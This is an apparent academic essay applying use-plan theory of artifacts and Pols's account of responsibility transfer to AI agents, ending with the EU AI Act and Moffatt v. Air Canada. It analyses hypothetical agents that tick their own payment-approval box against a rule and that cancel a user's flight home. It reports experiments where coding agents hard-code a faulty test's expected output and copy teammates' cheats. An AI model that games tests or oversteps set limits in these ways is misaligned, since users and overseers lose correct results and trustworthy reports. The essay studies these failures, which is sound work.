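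An agent with a good plan can still get the wrong result. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) examined 717 tasks in which the agent's plan had the top quality rating, and 235 of them, about a third, ended in a wrong result. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong, as it would if it booked the approved flight for the wrong day. In most of the others, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. Participants were most confident when the agent planned and carried out the task alone, and less confident when they took part. Stronger models will make fewer of these mistakes, but the agents that Oota and colleagues tested often departed from their own written plans, so a user may still not get what she approved.

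She could keep checking while the agent works, but then she depends on its description of what it is doing. In the formative study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it performed. Participants also overlooked early mistakes because the agent carried on, and they expected it to correct itself later.

A passenger in a self-driving car can approve the route, but she can't approve a lane change in the half second available. When there is time, her approval means that somebody has read the plan before anything happens, which nobody did for the receipts program. But it can't replace a designer's testimony, because it shows the maker only that she found the plan plausible, which is little evidence that it will work.

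### Whether a record is enough

The maker of a general-purpose agent therefore relies mostly on the agent's record. Whether that can satisfy condition C depends on what the account *A* has to contain, and De Ridder does not require much. He calls an explanation of how the artifact works "very good evidence" for its function, but not the only kind. The ICE theory's own example of aspirin supports this. Doctors recommended the tablet for pain for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and they could still justifiably call it a painkiller.

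One could object that De Ridder makes this allowance for laypeople, whose trust is reasonable because engineers have better grounds than a record. If the engineers also have only a record, everyone's belief rests on it. I think a record can still support that belief, since the definition sets the same condition for designers and users, and the doctors were the experts of their day. But a layperson then gets no more from the maker's word than from reading the test results herself.

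The belief that the plan succeeds *because of* the capacity is harder to justify. Drug trials deal with this problem by giving some patients a dummy pill. In tests of agents, a model may get a good score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and a count of successes would include that run. METR searches its runs for such cases with keywords and language models, and several people then review the suspicious ones and correct the scores. The record therefore supports the belief only after someone has checked how the successes came about.

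Examining the runs also partly explains how the agent works. After the agent has fixed a bug, an engineer can break the work into steps: the model searched the code, wrote a change and requested a test, and the harness ran it. De Ridder accepts such purely functional explanations as good in many contexts, even though they don't explain how the components work. Here, however, the unexplained component is the model, which chose every step. Saying that the agent works because its model picks sensible actions is a little like saying that a steam engine works because it contains something that pumps. The breakdown also comes too late for anyone who wanted to know beforehand whether the plan would work.

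The lack of a deeper explanation matters most for new kinds of request. The engine's designer could predict what would happen on the mountain because she knew what pushed the piston. The agent's maker can say that the agent has booked thousands of flights, but has little basis for predicting how it will handle a refund, or how a replacement model will handle the flights. Without knowing why the agent succeeds, its maker can't tell which differences between the tests and the customer's request are harmless.

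A maker's test record can therefore justify ascribing a function to an agent, but only the function tested, and only at the reliability measured. A 50 per cent horizon of 27 hours is a remarkable achievement, but it is no reason to believe that the agent will finish a given 27-hour job. Drug companies have the same gap in their knowledge, so they print on the leaflet which patients and doses they have tested. A maker that offers help with anything claims more than its record can support, even if the claim turns out to be true for most of the people who rely on it.

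## Malfunction, misuse and uses the machine invents

When a coffee maker produces no coffee, the only plan to check is the one in its leaflet. The machine has malfunctioned if the user followed that plan, but she misused it if she poured the water into the filter. Houkes and Vermaas (2010) acknowledge in *Malfunctioning* that their account of using and designing explains much more about such failures than their account of functions does. An agent that plans its own actions adds a second plan, and the same action may fail under one plan and succeed under the other. Applying Houkes and Vermaas's standards to such an agent means extending the theory.

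### Five ways for a trip to go wrong

Suppose the maker of the traveller's agent advertises that it can arrange trips with several stops. She asks for a trip to Lisbon with two days in London on the way, and the agent books a flight out of London that leaves before she lands there. It makes mistakes like this on nearly every such trip because it lacks the advertised planning ability. This is a malfunction, because she carried out the recognized plan but didn't reach her goal.

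The traveller can say this because she had the maker's assurance. Under the ICE theory, an engineer who has seen the agent fail in tests can't say it, because she doesn't believe that the agent has the capacity. The same applies to the man who discovers that his phone has no microphone.

Occasional failures are harder to classify. If the agent gets 19 in 20 such trips right and hers is the one it gets wrong, nothing in it is broken, and the same request may work tomorrow. One could say that it has the capacity and failed to exercise it, but most people would call a toaster faulty if it burned one slice in twenty, and the theory doesn't set a failure rate above which an artifact malfunctions.

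Losing an ability isn't always a malfunction. Scheele compares a car that can no longer move with one that has a new, cleaner engine. The second car has lost some of its capacity to contribute to global warming, but nobody would call this a malfunction, because that was never the car's function. If an update makes the agent worse at writing limericks, this is a malfunction only if writing them is part of its proper function. A maker that advertised the agent as able to help with anything would find it hard to deny that it is.

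The user can also state the goal badly. The traveller's conference starts on 11 May, but she types 12 May, and the agent books a good flight that arrives a day late. The agent achieved the goal she gave it, so it hasn't malfunctioned, unless its maker had promised that it would check dates against her calendar. "Improper use" doesn't fit well either. Vermaas and Houkes distinguish users who misunderstand a plan from users who deliberately ignore it, and point out that designers need different remedies for each. The words "push" and "pull" on a door help people who want to open it correctly, while a mechanical closer shuts it for people who would leave it open. The traveller understood the plan and meant to follow it, but she typed the wrong date.

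In another case, she asks the agent to get the cost of the trip below 900 euros, and it cancels her flight home. Every step of the machine's plan works, and the trip now costs 780 euros, but the plan serves a goal she didn't mean. Relative to the user's plan this is a malfunction, since she used the agent as its maker recommends and now has no way home. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) allows that an artifact can malfunction relative to people's intentions while it operates according to its actual structure.

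The agent's mistake resembles a designer's, because in Vermaas and Houkes's theory a designer also has to settle on an attainable version of her users' goal. But she normally does this once for all users, who can read on the packaging what the product is for. The agent does it for each request, and the traveller learns that it left out the return trip only when she looks for her ticket. One could also blame her wording, since she never mentioned coming home, though any human assistant would have assumed it. The theory has standards for how well designers communicate plans to users, but none for how well a machine should understand a user's request.

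An agent can also break limits that its designers set. Suppose they have instructed it never to pay without the traveller's approval. A cheap fare is about to expire while she is asleep, so the agent ticks the approval box itself and pays, and she wakes up with the ticket she wanted. Her use was proper and effective, so nothing malfunctioned on Houkes and Vermaas's rough definition, even though the agent plainly did something wrong.

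One solution is to give the limit a function of its own. If a circular saw cuts perfectly while its blade guard is stuck open, the guard malfunctions. This solution works well if the limit is code in the harness that should have blocked the payment. If the limit is a sentence in the model's instructions, it is harder to identify a broken part, because the model received a rule and acted against it. We could say that the agent broke a rule rather than malfunctioned, as a speeding chauffeur does, but only if it can follow a plan in the way a user does. The theory therefore gives no clear answer until that dispute is settled.

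The same dispute affects cases in which the agent uses a tool in a way its designers didn't intend. Suppose the agent starts each session with an empty history, so it saves the traveller's seat preferences for later sessions in a calendar entry for next January, although the calendar was designed for appointments. If a person did this, the use would be rational but improper, like soothing a baby with a hair dryer. If a machine can't be a user, nobody has used the calendar improperly, because the traveller never planned to keep notes there. In *Knowledge of artefact functions* (2006), Houkes bases improper use on designers telling users how they should use an artifact. The calendar's designers gave their instructions to people, and it is unclear whether those instructions also apply to a program.

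### Machines that find new uses

Houkes and Vermaas have a finer classification for unintended uses. Van de Poel reports that a 2006 paper by Houkes and Vermaas distinguishes three ways of using an artifact:

- *Passive* using follows the plan that the designers communicated.
- *Idiosyncratic* using departs from that plan for the user's own purposes, without telling other prospective users.
- *Innovative* using develops a new plan and communicates it to others, which makes the user a designer.

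An agent that opens the skill for PDF forms and works through its five steps can count as a passive user only if the plan makes a difference, which it often didn't for Devstral-small.

The agent that keeps notes in the calendar is an idiosyncratic user if it doesn't share this use with others. Keeping the use private is harder for an agent than for a person, because the harness may log everything the agent does and other agents may read the log. The agent also has to leave itself instructions, because its next session won't remember the use. In this it resembles Houkes's borderline designer, who only memorizes a plan, but it is unclear whether a later session that reads the instructions is remembering its own plan or receiving one from another agent.

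Some agents are built to pass on what they find. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes libraries of hundreds or thousands of reusable procedures. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes SkillWeaver, a system whose agents explore websites, identify recurring patterns of interaction, and turn them into functions that other agents can call.

Suppose one such agent works out how to search an airline's website for the cheapest day to fly in a given month and stores the steps as a function. If the airline's designers had already provided for such searches, the agent has only passed on their plan for the website, which Houkes doesn't count as designing. But the function is a new object with its own plan, which is to enter two cities and a month and read the result. Vermaas and Houkes's broad definition of a designer seems to cover the agent that wrote it.

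They also distinguish professional redesigning, which relies on technological knowledge and systematic experience, from innovative use, which relies on everyday knowledge. A machine could do either. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* mentions a system for scientific work that checks every skill for correctness before adding it to its library. The gardeners who used beer against slugs were less systematic.

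Van de Poel would probably reject the conclusion that the program is a designer. On his 2020 account, an artifact embodies a value if someone designed it for that value and using it promotes the value because of that design. A sea dike embodies safety. A bread knife can kill people but doesn't embody killing, because nobody designed it to kill. A badly designed pacemaker doesn't embody well-being, because using it doesn't promote well-being. He argues that artificial agents can't embed values in anything because they have no intentions. He doesn't say outright that they can't design, but for Houkes, constructing a use plan also requires intentions.

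Suppose an agent's search function has a line that leaves out airlines with poor safety records. On this account, oddly, the function embodies safety if a person wrote the line to protect passengers, but not if the agent wrote the same line on its own. Van de Poel can reply that the people who built the agent may have designed it for safety, so the value comes from them. That is plausible for a safety filter, but less so for a trick that nobody foresaw.

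### A cheat that spreads among agents

Whether the writer of a flight search counts as a designer hardly matters, but the question matters more when agents pass on something that people have forbidden. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents. *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

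Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run tests on its code. One test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. For example, the test might expect 8 where the right answer was 7. The instructions forbade agents to modify the tests or write code that treated particular test inputs as special cases. An agent that couldn't complete the task under these rules was supposed to write ABORT and explain why. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned 8 for that one input.

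The test malfunctions here, because an agent that submits correct code is using it properly but gets the wrong verdict. A cheating agent copies answers from the test, a use its designer didn't intend, and also breaks a limit that people set.

In most experiments, agents worked in teams with a shared record, a file showing the code their teammates had submitted. The file usually labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. The results in the table come from several experiments, all with the model gpt-5.6-luna.

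| Situation | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with nothing in the record yet | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Other models from OpenAI also cheated more after they saw an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other Claude models may not do the same. Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

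To count as an innovative user, and so as a designer, the first cheater would have had to construct a new plan and communicate it. The plan was probably not new. Whoever wrote the instructions already knew this way of cheating, because they included a rule against special cases, and 133 of 408 agents came up with it before seeing any teammate's work. Each of them was following a familiar plan, though they had to write new code to fit the cheat to their own problem.

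Communication is the weaker part of the case. The cheater submitted its code for grading, and the harness copied the code into the record. Recommending the cheat in the team chat made no difference, as 53 of 84 agents cheated with the recommendation and 54 without it. Agents did pay attention to the chat, since a warning from an honest teammate reduced the number to 18. So the cheat spread without anything like a designer's recommendation, and the cheater looks more like an idiosyncratic user whose trick the harness published.

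In use-plan terms, the code conveyed the plan and the label made it look proper, as a designer's testimony normally would. After a warning, 82 per cent of agents still cheated if the record labelled the cheat accepted, compared with 20 per cent if the cheat had no label. Vaid attributes this to agents treating the label as permission, a reason some of them gave in writing. But the record also showed them a method that worked, which helps explain why so many copied a cheat labelled rejected.

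The 2009 definition of proper use, which looks to acknowledged designers, handles this case better than Houkes and Vermaas's 2010 definition, which asks only whether a community deems the plan acceptable. Under the 2010 definition, one could argue that cheating had become proper use for the team. Scheele allows different groups of users to have different proper functions for the same artifact, and the teams had a pattern of use, with the labels as a crude form of the social enforcement he requires. But an automatic check assigned those labels by comparing the code with a faulty test, and nobody in the team had agreed to anything. The people who set the task also belong to the relevant community, and they had forbidden the cheat.

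Vaid also tested whether a single cheat could spread through a larger organization, by planting one cheater in networks of 256 agents where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. With no labels or warnings, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends a good deal on the task. The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

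Hu and colleagues trained agents on coding tasks in ways that encouraged reward hacking, and found that even agents built on small open models could induce it in stronger commercial ones. They also found that the cheating could bias a system towards assigning more tasks to the agents that cheated. A bad plan can therefore become more common without any agent recommending it, because the system gives more work to the agents that use it.

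### Losing the values designed into a machine

In van de Poel's terms, an AI system *disembodies* a value it originally embodied if it adapts so that it no longer promotes that value under normal circumstances. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (2023), he argues that careful design can't fully prevent this. Some unintended consequences come from carelessness, but others come from things nobody could have known, or from events and choices still to come. Adaptive machines are especially prone to the last two kinds, because their properties depend on how they develop in use.

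For example, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that an agent's safety training had less effect on how it handled unsafe coding requests after it had accumulated strategies from earlier work. In a customer-service scenario, particular incidents could suddenly trigger this change. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports a similar weakening, both in single agents that explored what benefited them and in groups of agents that imitated one another.

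Scheele's distinction helps classify these losses. If refusing dangerous requests is part of what the agent is for, losing that ability is a malfunction, even if the agent writes code as well as ever. If the agent is only for writing code, the loss is not a malfunction, because refusing was never part of its proper function. A maker that wants to call the loss a malfunction should therefore include such refusals in the purpose it communicates.

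Some researchers hope to prevent such losses by building moral reasoning into the machines. Van de Poel replies that this would make the machines more complex and could produce more unintended consequences. He recommends that people monitor how a system changes and save versions of it, so they can go back to an earlier one. This should work for an agent whose memory has gone bad, since someone can restore the old memory.

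Restoring an earlier version of the model wouldn't have helped in Vaid's experiments, because the models never changed and the tendency to cheat came mostly from the conversation. In one experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem with an empty record, and 70 per cent of them cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no cheat. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated.

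Whether these agents had disembodied a value depends on what counts as normal circumstances. If working alone is normal, the model embodied honesty about tests, and the team led it to act against that value. If working in a team with a shared record is also normal, the model never fully embodied the value, because it cheats 94 per cent of the time after seeing one accepted cheat. The second description becomes more accurate as more agents work in teams.

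Van de Poel also suggested in 2020 that the coded rules that regulate artificial agents may be a better place to embed values than the agents themselves. Vaid's results partly support this. In one comparison, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after being told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated when they were not told this. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault under the same rules that led other models to cheat, so the choice of model matters too. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which changes the rule but not the models. It is not yet known whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop other agents from copying it.

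## Who is responsible for what the machine does

When the traveller's agent cancels her flight home to save money, someone has to pay for another ticket, and someone may be to blame. Houkes and Vermaas explain how a designer's plan reaches a user, but they don't ask how this affects either one's moral responsibility. Auke Pols (2009), in *Transferring Responsibility Through Use Plans*, argues that a designer who communicates a use plan gives the user control over the artifact and, with that control, part of the responsibility.

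Pols writes about moral responsibility, not legal liability, though he assumes that the two overlap. He also simplifies by imagining one engineer who makes a product for one user, whereas most products come from teams and companies.

### Two kinds of control

Pols takes his account of responsibility from *Responsibility and Control* (1998), by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On their view, someone is morally responsible if it is appropriate to react to her with attitudes such as gratitude or resentment. Aristotle held that ignorance and force can excuse a person, and Fischer and Ravizza concentrate on force, which they understand as a lack of control. Someone under hypnosis lacks control because he doesn't respond to reasons. Someone who hands her wallet to an armed robber does respond to a reason, her wish to stay alive, so she is responsible for handing it over, though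 hardly anyone would blame her.

Fischer and Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control using the example of Sally, who is learning to drive in a car with dual controls. She steers right at a turn. If she had steered left, the instructor would have taken over and turned the car right anyway. Sally has *guidance control*, because she freely performs the action. Only the instructor has *regulative control*, which includes the power to make the car go another way. Both are fully responsible for where the car goes. Sally freely steered it there and could be expected to know what would happen, and the instructor could have prevented it.

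One person's responsibility can grow without another's shrinking. The word "transfer" fits this a little awkwardly, because it suggests that the engineer gives up whatever the user receives.

Fischer and Ravizza assume that the car works and that Sally knows how to drive it. Pols uses the use plan to explain where this knowledge comes from. Someone who knows nothing about cars can turn a wheel and press a pedal. Once she has learned the plan, she can understand these same movements as steering right and accelerating, and so intend to do those things. The plan doesn't give her the skill to carry it out, so its designer has to warn her if skill is needed. For Pols, a user also exercises control when she keeps an artifact's behaviour from getting out of hand, as a driver does when she fits snow chains before an icy stretch of road.

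### The five conditions

According to Pols, an engineer E transfers moral responsibility for an artifact A to a user U if:

1. E is morally responsible for A.
2. E successfully communicates at least one rational use plan P for A to U.
3. P can physically be carried out with A under normal conditions.
4. U is able to carry out P.
5. U has access to A.

Pols uses a car to illustrate how responsibility transfers from designer to user. The engineer took on responsibility for the car when she accepted her job and designed it. She communicates the use plan through the manual and the shape of the pedals, and driving schools teach much of the rest. She tests the car to make sure people can carry out the plan with it. The buyer learns to drive and has access to the car. The transfer fails if a construction fault that the engineer could reasonably have prevented makes the plan impossible to carry out.

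These conditions are enough to transfer responsibility to a user, but a user can also become responsible without a transfer. Pols allows that someone who gets a plan from elsewhere, or experiments with an artifact, can take responsibility for it. For example, someone who bakes an egg on a car's bonnet can't hold the manufacturer responsible for damage to the paint.

Engineers also keep some responsibilities no matter what they tell users. Professional codes require them to protect the public, so an engineer who knowingly builds a torture device acts irresponsibly even if the buyer gets excellent instructions. A maker may have to recall a product when tests reveal a defect.

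The requirement of successful communication is the hardest to apply. Pols concedes that there is no clear boundary between common knowledge and what an engineer has to mention, and that a manual full of warnings may put people off reading it.

### The traffic lock at Abcoude

Pols tests his conditions on a device that the Dutch municipality of Abcoude installed on an exit road in 2006 to keep drivers from cutting through the village at rush hour. The road narrowed at a traffic light, and signs stated that only one car could pass at each green. An obstacle rose out of the road when the light turned red and sank at the next green.

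Far fewer drivers cut through the village, but over forty cars hit the obstacle within half a year. The crashes caused oil leaks and traffic jams, and some drivers used the bicycle path to get round the jams. The municipality switched the lock off for a time and made the obstacle easier to notice. Accidents apparently became less common afterward.

Pols applies his conditions twice, because the municipality had two roles. As a user, it received the lock from the engineers with a plan that worked, so responsibility moved to the municipality. It then acted as an engineer by building the lock into a public road for drivers to use. The drivers had access to the road and the skill to pass the lock safely, but the municipality hadn't successfully communicated the plan to them. At an ordinary red light, a driver can choose to go through and risk a fine. Drivers at Abcoude thought they still had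 this choice, but the obstacle took it away. Pols gives the same diagnosis in *Verantwoordelijkheid overdragen met gebruiksplannen* (2010), a lecture to Dutch engineers.

One could object that the drivers knew what a red light means. A project leader in Abcoude told Pols that most of the crashes happened because people drove through the red light. In January 2009, the magistrate in Utrecht found the municipality partially liable for two of the three accidents he examined, because its safety measures at the time were insufficient. The ruling only partly supports Pols's diagnosis, since the drivers also bore some of the cost. His framework places responsibility on either the engineer's side or the user's, but the court divided it.

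*Aansprakelijkheid in het algemeen en meer specifiek aansprakelijkheid van de wegbeheerder* (Matthijssen 2008) describes a case about a similar lock in Vianen, where a Dutch court also divided liability. A driver's engine stalled at the green light. The light turned red, but the obstacle hadn't risen, so he drove on and it came up under his car. The road had plenty of signs, but the court found it unclear whether he should have waited because the light was red or gone ahead because no car had passed yet. It held him 70 per cent liable and the municipality 30 per cent. Matthijssen suspects that the municipality's share would have been higher if the driver hadn't known the spot well. In use-plan terms, the municipality had communicated a plan that didn't cover a stalled engine.

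### When the user hands over a task

In Pols's framework, users perform the actions themselves, so applying his conditions to an agent that makes its own plans extends the framework. The result depends on whether the plan P in those conditions is the user's or the machine's.

| Condition | P is the user's plan | P is the machine's plan |
|---|---|---|
| The maker is responsible for the agent | Holds, though several companies may share the responsibility | Holds in the same way |
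| The maker communicates a rational plan | Holds for the kinds of task the maker has tested | Fails, because the plan doesn't exist when she gets the agent |
| The plan can physically be carried out | Usually holds | Uncertain until the agent tries |
| The user is able to carry it out | Holds for stating a goal, doubtful for checking the result | Fails, because the agent performs the actions |
| The user has access to the artifact | Holds | Holds only while she can watch the agent and stop it |

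The user's plan comes close to meeting all five conditions, so some responsibility moves to the traveller, but she gains control only over the actions in that plan. If she types the wrong date for her conference, she has guidance control over the mistake and can be expected to know that she'll arrive late. But she can't be expected to know that a request to save money will leave her without a flight home, so her ignorance excuses her unless she should have looked into what the agent might do.

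She is less able to check the result than she seems, since people who review an agent's work often miss its errors. A car's designer may assume that drivers have learned to drive, and driving schools and tests support that assumption. An agent's maker could likewise tell customers that checking takes skill, but there is no comparable training or testing for people who check an agent's work.

The traveller may also be wrong about how much control she has. If her agent can tick its own approval box, she may think she can stop a payment that will go ahead anyway. Drivers at Abcoude made the opposite mistake when they thought they could go through a light that would stop them.

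A user who watches the agent and can interrupt it is in the same position as Sally's instructor, and is responsible if she lets a bad booking go ahead. If the user is asleep, nobody is in that position unless the maker is monitoring the agent. The agent is in Sally's position, but few people would resent it for the cancelled flight as they would resent a careless assistant.

### Leaving responsibility with the maker

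In Pols's framework, the simplest answer is that the maker stays responsible if responsibility fails to transfer to the user. The maker built a machine that chooses its own actions and sold it to people who can't foresee those actions, so the maker is responsible for what it does.

The maker of a machine that makes its own plans can't foresee those plans. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn as they operate create a "responsibility gap", because their manufacturers can no longer predict or control what they do, so nobody can fairly be blamed. But being unable to predict a machine's actions is a weaker excuse than it sounds. The maker of a booking agent doesn't know which flight it will cancel by mistake, but does know that it sometimes misreads requests, and may know how often. Someone who releases a product with a known failure rate can't plead the kind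 of ignorance that excuses people.

Pols mentions, but doesn't adopt, another approach that assigns responsibility to whoever is in the best position to bring about good effects or avoid bad ones, whatever they did or knew. Sweden applies this to its roads by making the designers of the road system ultimately responsible for safety, so that one person's mistake doesn't have to kill anyone, though drivers still have their own duties. For agents, this approach favours holding the maker responsible when the same error affects many customers, since one correction helps them all, and the user responsible when she alone has the relevant information, such as the date of her conference.

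### Answering for the decision to delegate

Another answer is that the user is responsible because she chose to hand the task over. Kolt (*Governing AI Agents*, 2025) compares her to a *principal*, the legal term for someone who has another person act on her behalf. He combines the law on such relationships with the economic theory of what goes wrong in them, for example when the person who does the work knows more than the one who asked for it.

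Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to make a million dollars on a retail platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction leaves unclear whether the agent may use any platform, when it has to ask for consent, and whether it may pass work on to other agents. A user who leaves this much open has made a riskier decision than one who asks for a train ticket, and it seems fair to hold her responsible for that decision.

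The comparison is imperfect. American law defines agency as a relationship in which the agent consents to act on the principal's behalf and subject to her control, and it is doubtful whether software can consent to anything. Kolt also argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, which work on people, may fail with AI agents because nobody can interpret their decisions or keep up with their speed and scale. An employer can check a secretary's references before hiring him and dismiss him if he is careless. The traveller can similarly read reviews and cancel her subscription, but neither will solve her immediate problem of getting home.

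Delegation makes the user responsible for what she could sensibly decide in advance, such as whether to give the agent her main bank card or one with a spending limit. It is a poor basis for holding her responsible for each action the agent then takes.

Ownership is another possible basis for responsibility. In *Transferring Moral Responsibility for Technological Hazards*, Robaey (2016) argues that people who own genetically modified seeds have a responsibility to do no harm with them. She draws on use plans to propose five conditions for a good transfer of this responsibility, and her example of a use plan is the seed company Monsanto's guide for farmers. Like agents, these seeds have hazards that are partly unknown when the buyer gets them. But her argument doesn't easily apply to agents, because most people subscribe to an agent rather than own one, and its maker can replace the model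 overnight.

### Machines that respond to human reasons

A third group of researchers wants to design machines so that there is always a person who can fairly be responsible. They call this *meaningful human control*. The phrase became prominent in 2015, when scientists and entrepreneurs called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond such control. Calvert, Johnsen and George, in *Automated Vehicles*, apply the idea to self-driving cars and describe two conditions:

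- *Tracking*: the system's behaviour follows human reasons and intentions, from general ones such as not harming people to personal ones such as a comfortable ride.
- *Tracing*: there is always a person who oversees the system, directly or indirectly, and is responsible for what it does. This could be a passenger, an employee in a control centre or the designer.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out these conditions in 2018, basing them on Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control. Pols's idea has the same source, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven locate responsiveness to reasons in the whole system of people and machines.

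Calvert and colleagues describe a car whose sensors work badly at dusk. Its designers can respond to the reason not to hurt anyone by letting it drive itself only in daylight, and a law can forbid using it outside those conditions. In another example, double-parked vehicles block the lane, and the car won't cross the solid line on its own. Someone in a traffic centre can assess the situation and permit the car to cross. The system then tracks both the general reason behind the rule and the reason for an exception, and a person has made the decision.

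Under current practice, the driver of an automated vehicle is always responsible. Calvert and colleagues reject this as a long-term solution because people want cars in which they can read the newspaper.

Tracking explains what went wrong with the cancelled flight better than the other answers do. The traveller's reasons included getting home, and the agent responded only to the sentence about 900 euros. Tracking also suggests that the agent should ask before it does anything irreversible. But it gives no guidance when people's reasons conflict, as when a passenger is late and would like the car to break the speed limit. Calvert and colleagues leave it to governments, manufacturers and other groups to work out how such reasons relate to one another.

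Tracing has a different weakness. If indirect oversight is enough, every product meets the condition, because every product has a designer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven go further, requiring at least one person to understand what the system can do and recognize her own moral responsibility for its effects. The maker of a general-purpose agent would have to name that person before anything went wrong. For cars, Calvert and colleagues similarly suggest that the parties go through possible accidents in advance and ask who would be responsible for each.

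### Plans and users in the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act uses concepts much like those of use-plan theory. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text, which legislators changed in July 2026. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. A *deployer* is a person or body that uses the system under its own authority.

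| Use-plan theory | AI Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Provider | A provider can have someone else do the designing |
| Use plan | Intended purpose, with its context and conditions of use | The purpose need not include an ordered series of actions |
| Communication | Instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation | Only information from the provider counts |
| Proper use | Use that accords with the intended purpose | The provider defines it, not the community |
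| User | Deployer | Only people and organizations qualify, and private use doesn't count |

The *instructions for use* describe the system's "intended purpose and proper use" to the deployer. As in Houkes and Vermaas's theory, a designer's private intentions matter little until she communicates them.

Under the Act, a deployer must be a person or an organization, so an agent can't be one, and the dispute about whether machines can be users doesn't arise. But the Act's definition of *reasonably foreseeable misuse* includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, so one machine can cause the misuse of another without legally being its user. The traveller isn't a deployer either if she is going on holiday, but her employer is one if it has the agent book its staff's conference trips.

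Deciding to delegate can be enough to make someone a deployer. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines on the Act's transparency rules, published in November, treat a deployer as whoever assumes responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used, even without technical control of it. A company that hires an advertising agency without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer.

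The Act's strictest rules cover *high-risk* systems, which include those for recruitment and for assessing credit. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude those uses, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. A maker that offers an agent for any task therefore takes on duties for uses it may not have tested.

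The draft also covers people who find new uses. If an employer turns a general agent into a tool for ranking job applicants, the system can become high-risk and the employer can take on a provider's duties. Houkes similarly counts a user who invents a use as a designer, but only if she tells others about it, whereas under the Act changing the purpose is enough.

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them, though it describes these views as "only preliminary". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that an agent built on another company's model creates two regulated objects. The model's provider has one set of duties, the agent's provider has another, and the deployer may have a third. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines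 Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) notes that several agents whose outputs feed into one decision count as a single system for classification. This keeps a maker from avoiding the strict rules by dividing the work among agents.

Some of the duties for high-risk systems amount to a legal demand for regulative control. The provider must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. This last duty stays with the provider, like the responsibilities that Pols says engineers can't transfer.

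These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), most of the Act applies from 2 August 2026, but the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that legislators postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

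The Act also doesn't determine who compensates the traveller for her ticket. A British Columbia tribunal decided a similar claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told a customer that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to compensate him. In Pols's terms, the company had communicated a plan that nobody could carry out. But the chatbot only gave advice and the customer bought the ticket himself, so he could point to the instructions he had followed. The traveller received no instructions about her return flight, and the agent's log may be her only evidence of why it cancelled the booking.
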